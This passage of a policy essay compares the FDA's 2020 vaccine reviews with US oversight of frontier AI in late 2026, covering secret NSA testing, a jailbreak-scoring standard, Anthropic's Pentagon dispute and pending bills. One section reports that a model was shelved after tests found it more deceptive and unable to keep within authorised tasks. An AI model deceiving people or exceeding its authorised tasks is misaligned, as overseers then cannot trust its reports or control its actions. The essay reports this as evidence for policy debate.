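Some public work has continued. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that it was the first from Scale's partnership with CAISI. Outsiders can criticise the questions in a published benchmark, but they can't learn from it how a particular unreleased model scored or what score would be too dangerous.

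### The FDA in 2020 and AI oversight now

| | FDA and COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | Federal oversight of frontier models, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Power to refuse** | Yes, though the health secretary could override the agency | No general power. Export controls and informal requests have served instead |
| **Published standard** | 50 percent efficacy and a median of two months' follow-up | None. The benchmarks are classified and the framework was still unpublished in October |
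| **Independent advisers** | Outside experts debated and voted in public | The June order provides for none |
| **Public data** | The FDA posted papers before the advisers met | The NSA's tests are classified, and officials told CAISI to pause its reports |
| **Promoter separate from judge** | Mostly. Companies applied, and the FDA decided | Weak. The NSA belongs to a department that wants to use the models |

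The lack of a standard probably matters most. The FDA's published rules helped its commissioner resist the White House, and companies could learn from them what evidence to collect. Anthropic had no such rule to follow in June. It points out that governments have no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak must be before they should act.

Anthropic has begun drafting a standard for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what any cheap model offers would score low on the first measure, however alarming it looked. This is a sensible start, but the companies that would have to obey the standard are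 writing it, whereas in 2020 the FDA wrote the standard for vaccines and the manufacturers promised to meet it.

A government has good reasons to keep some of the test material secret, since attackers could learn from a published hacking test and developers could train their models to pass it. But it can still publish the pass mark. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a similar approach, with classified attack tests and a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, that tells developers whether their models face review.

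Promoter and judge were not fully separate in 2020 either, since Peter Marks helped to design Operation Warp Speed before he judged its vaccines. In AI the roles overlap more. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5, Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked to "analyze and approve" the model and "strengthen America's leadership in AI." A regulator that both promotes and judges AI may approve a model too readily because the country wants to win. It may also favour one company over another, and secret criteria would make either mistake hard to detect.

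The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened. But the June order contains no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so an outsider would have little basis for challenging such a choice.

Still, the order may have laid some of the groundwork for a binding test that models must pass before release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order rejected an "FDA for AI" but created the main thing such an agency would need, a government measurement of when a model has become dangerous. That seems right for hacking, and Congress could later attach legal consequences to the result. The order created no equivalent measurement for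 deception, loss of control or biological misuse.

### What the military wanted from its suppliers

The government's purchase contracts in 2020 strengthened the FDA by making some payments depend on its decisions. The Defense Department signed the contracts but did not decide whether the doses were safe.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerns a different question, which is how far a supplier may restrict the military's use of its product. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*,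 October 2026). A California court had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

The department has a serious argument that an elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters for how it fights. A supplier that can change or limit a model during a war also weakens its customer's defences, and the appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models posed a security risk. The case against the department is that it punished a company for stating safety limits during a negotiation. Other suppliers have probably noticed. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

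On 5 June, Trump also issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on military and intelligence uses of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the memorandum directs officials to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals." The systems they adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate within the law and government policy, but the listed requirements do not include following a supplier's own policy.

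These are reasonable qualities to require in a military system, and a purchaser who insisted on them could do a lot for safety. But the memorandum lets the national security agencies decide for themselves whether a system has them. This is as if the Defense Department had ordered the vaccines in 2020, tested them and declared them fit for its own troops, which is much closer to what China did with CanSino's vaccine.

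### A company that stopped its own model

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It shelved the release after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

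This is good evidence that a company's own release gate can work, even at real commercial cost. The gate also caught a kind of failure that the federal scheme was not designed to find. A classified hacking test would measure how well GPT-6.1 Astra could break into a computer, but not whether it could be trusted to refrain from doing so. Developers see a model months before anyone else, and only they can check it during training and before internal deployment.

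However, a company's own testing requirement cannot bind its competitors. The company also chooses the standard, grades the test and can change either. If it shelves a release, it might still use the model internally.

The vaccine makers' pledge of September 2020 was stronger than a company policy because it cited a regulator's published requirements. AI companies have no equivalent requirements to cite, and the largest companies seem to want them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed the administration for a settled review process instead of case-by-case decisions. Days before the June order against his company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary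 decisions."

### Should a security agency be the tester?

The case for the NSA is strong when the risk is hacking. Its staff include people who attack and defend computer networks for a living, and they can judge better than most civilian officials whether a model's exploit is dangerous or routine. The agency can also handle classified evidence that a public tester could not see, such as knowledge of a weakness in an American power station. Developers have reason to worry about handing over their most valuable models, and a secure government facility is one of the few places where they might accept doing so.

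The NSA's position in government also makes a warning from its director harder for a president or a company to ignore than one from a small standards office.

Mingyan Liu raises the main objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that secrecy and combined roles make errors hard to find. She points out that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert could notice a mistake. Only the people who chose the threshold could correct it if it were too high, letting dangerous models escape review, or too low, making harmless ones wait for weeks.

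Secrecy may also discourage cooperation. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, an anonymous lawyer asked why a developer would volunteer for government testing if it believed the tests were inaccurate and could still make it lose a product. The Congressional Research Service also raises the concern that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would create an attractive target for spies.

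Liu proposes keeping the tests classified and adding assessors between the developers and the federal agencies. The Defense Department would appoint the assessors from among its federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit or university-run organisations that do research for the government under long-term agreements. Her candidates include MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use.

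Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. This would directly address the fear of favouritism, and it would take little time or money because none of the criteria need to be secret. Adding an assessor would take more of both, but she thinks this is manageable because the centres already work under contract.

Her proposal does more to make assessors independent of companies than of the government. The Defense Department funds these centres, includes the NSA and wants the models for its own use. An assessor who disagreed with the NSA would be contradicting an important customer in a classified report. The FDA's advisers had no power to refuse a vaccine either, but they could disagree with the agency in public.

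Liu's centres could still catch technical errors, which would improve on the present arrangement. To catch political errors, they would need a way to tell Congress or the public when an agency had overruled them.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the bills in Congress

Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. It will consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report.

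*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This may be the most useful change since June, because auditors could look beyond hacking and examine a company's claims about alignment. But a developer that chooses and pays its auditor has some influence over it, and an auditor can only report a problem, so someone else needs the power to stop the model.

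Several bills would create the power to stop a model that fails its tests, but Congress had passed none of them by early December. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A month later, Restrepo described Trahan's next bill as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for frontier models (*The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). Trahan has since revised that bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a separate Senate draft would also give AI companies a legal duty of care.

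Anthropic has also written a bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, which it called "not precise enough," The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Stronger state laws |
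|---|---|---|
| **Senate draft, September** | Block models it finds unsafe | Overridden |
| **Anthropic's draft, as leaked** | Show a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Some overridden |
| **FRONTIER Act, revised** (Trahan) | New Commerce Department regulator could block dangerous models | Kept |
| **SAFE AI Act, draft** (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | New Commerce Department regulator could block dangerous models | Kept |
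| **MONITOR Act** (Schiff) | No release of an advanced model without approval | Kept |

These proposals differ most in whether developers must prove a model is safe or the government must prove it is dangerous. Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, as a vaccine does. Under a power to block, a model can be released unless officials act in time. Anthropic's draft would require officials to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent before they could block a model.

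The burden of proof would decide many cases, because existing tests can rarely show that a powerful model is safe or that it is about to cause a catastrophe. When the evidence is unclear, a licensing regulator can wait for more, while an official who must prove imminent danger will usually lose. If the FDA had needed to prove in court that a vaccine was about to harm people, it could not have insisted on two months of follow-up.

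Licensing also gives more power to whoever runs it, and the June episode shows how officials might use that power without clear rules. Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration is already doing. The improvement would come from adding what the present arrangement lacks, such as a published standard and a right to challenge a decision in court. It would also depend on the new regulator's independence. Trahan's, Schiff's and Beyer's bills would all put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary approved Fable 5 while promising to strengthen American leadership in AI.
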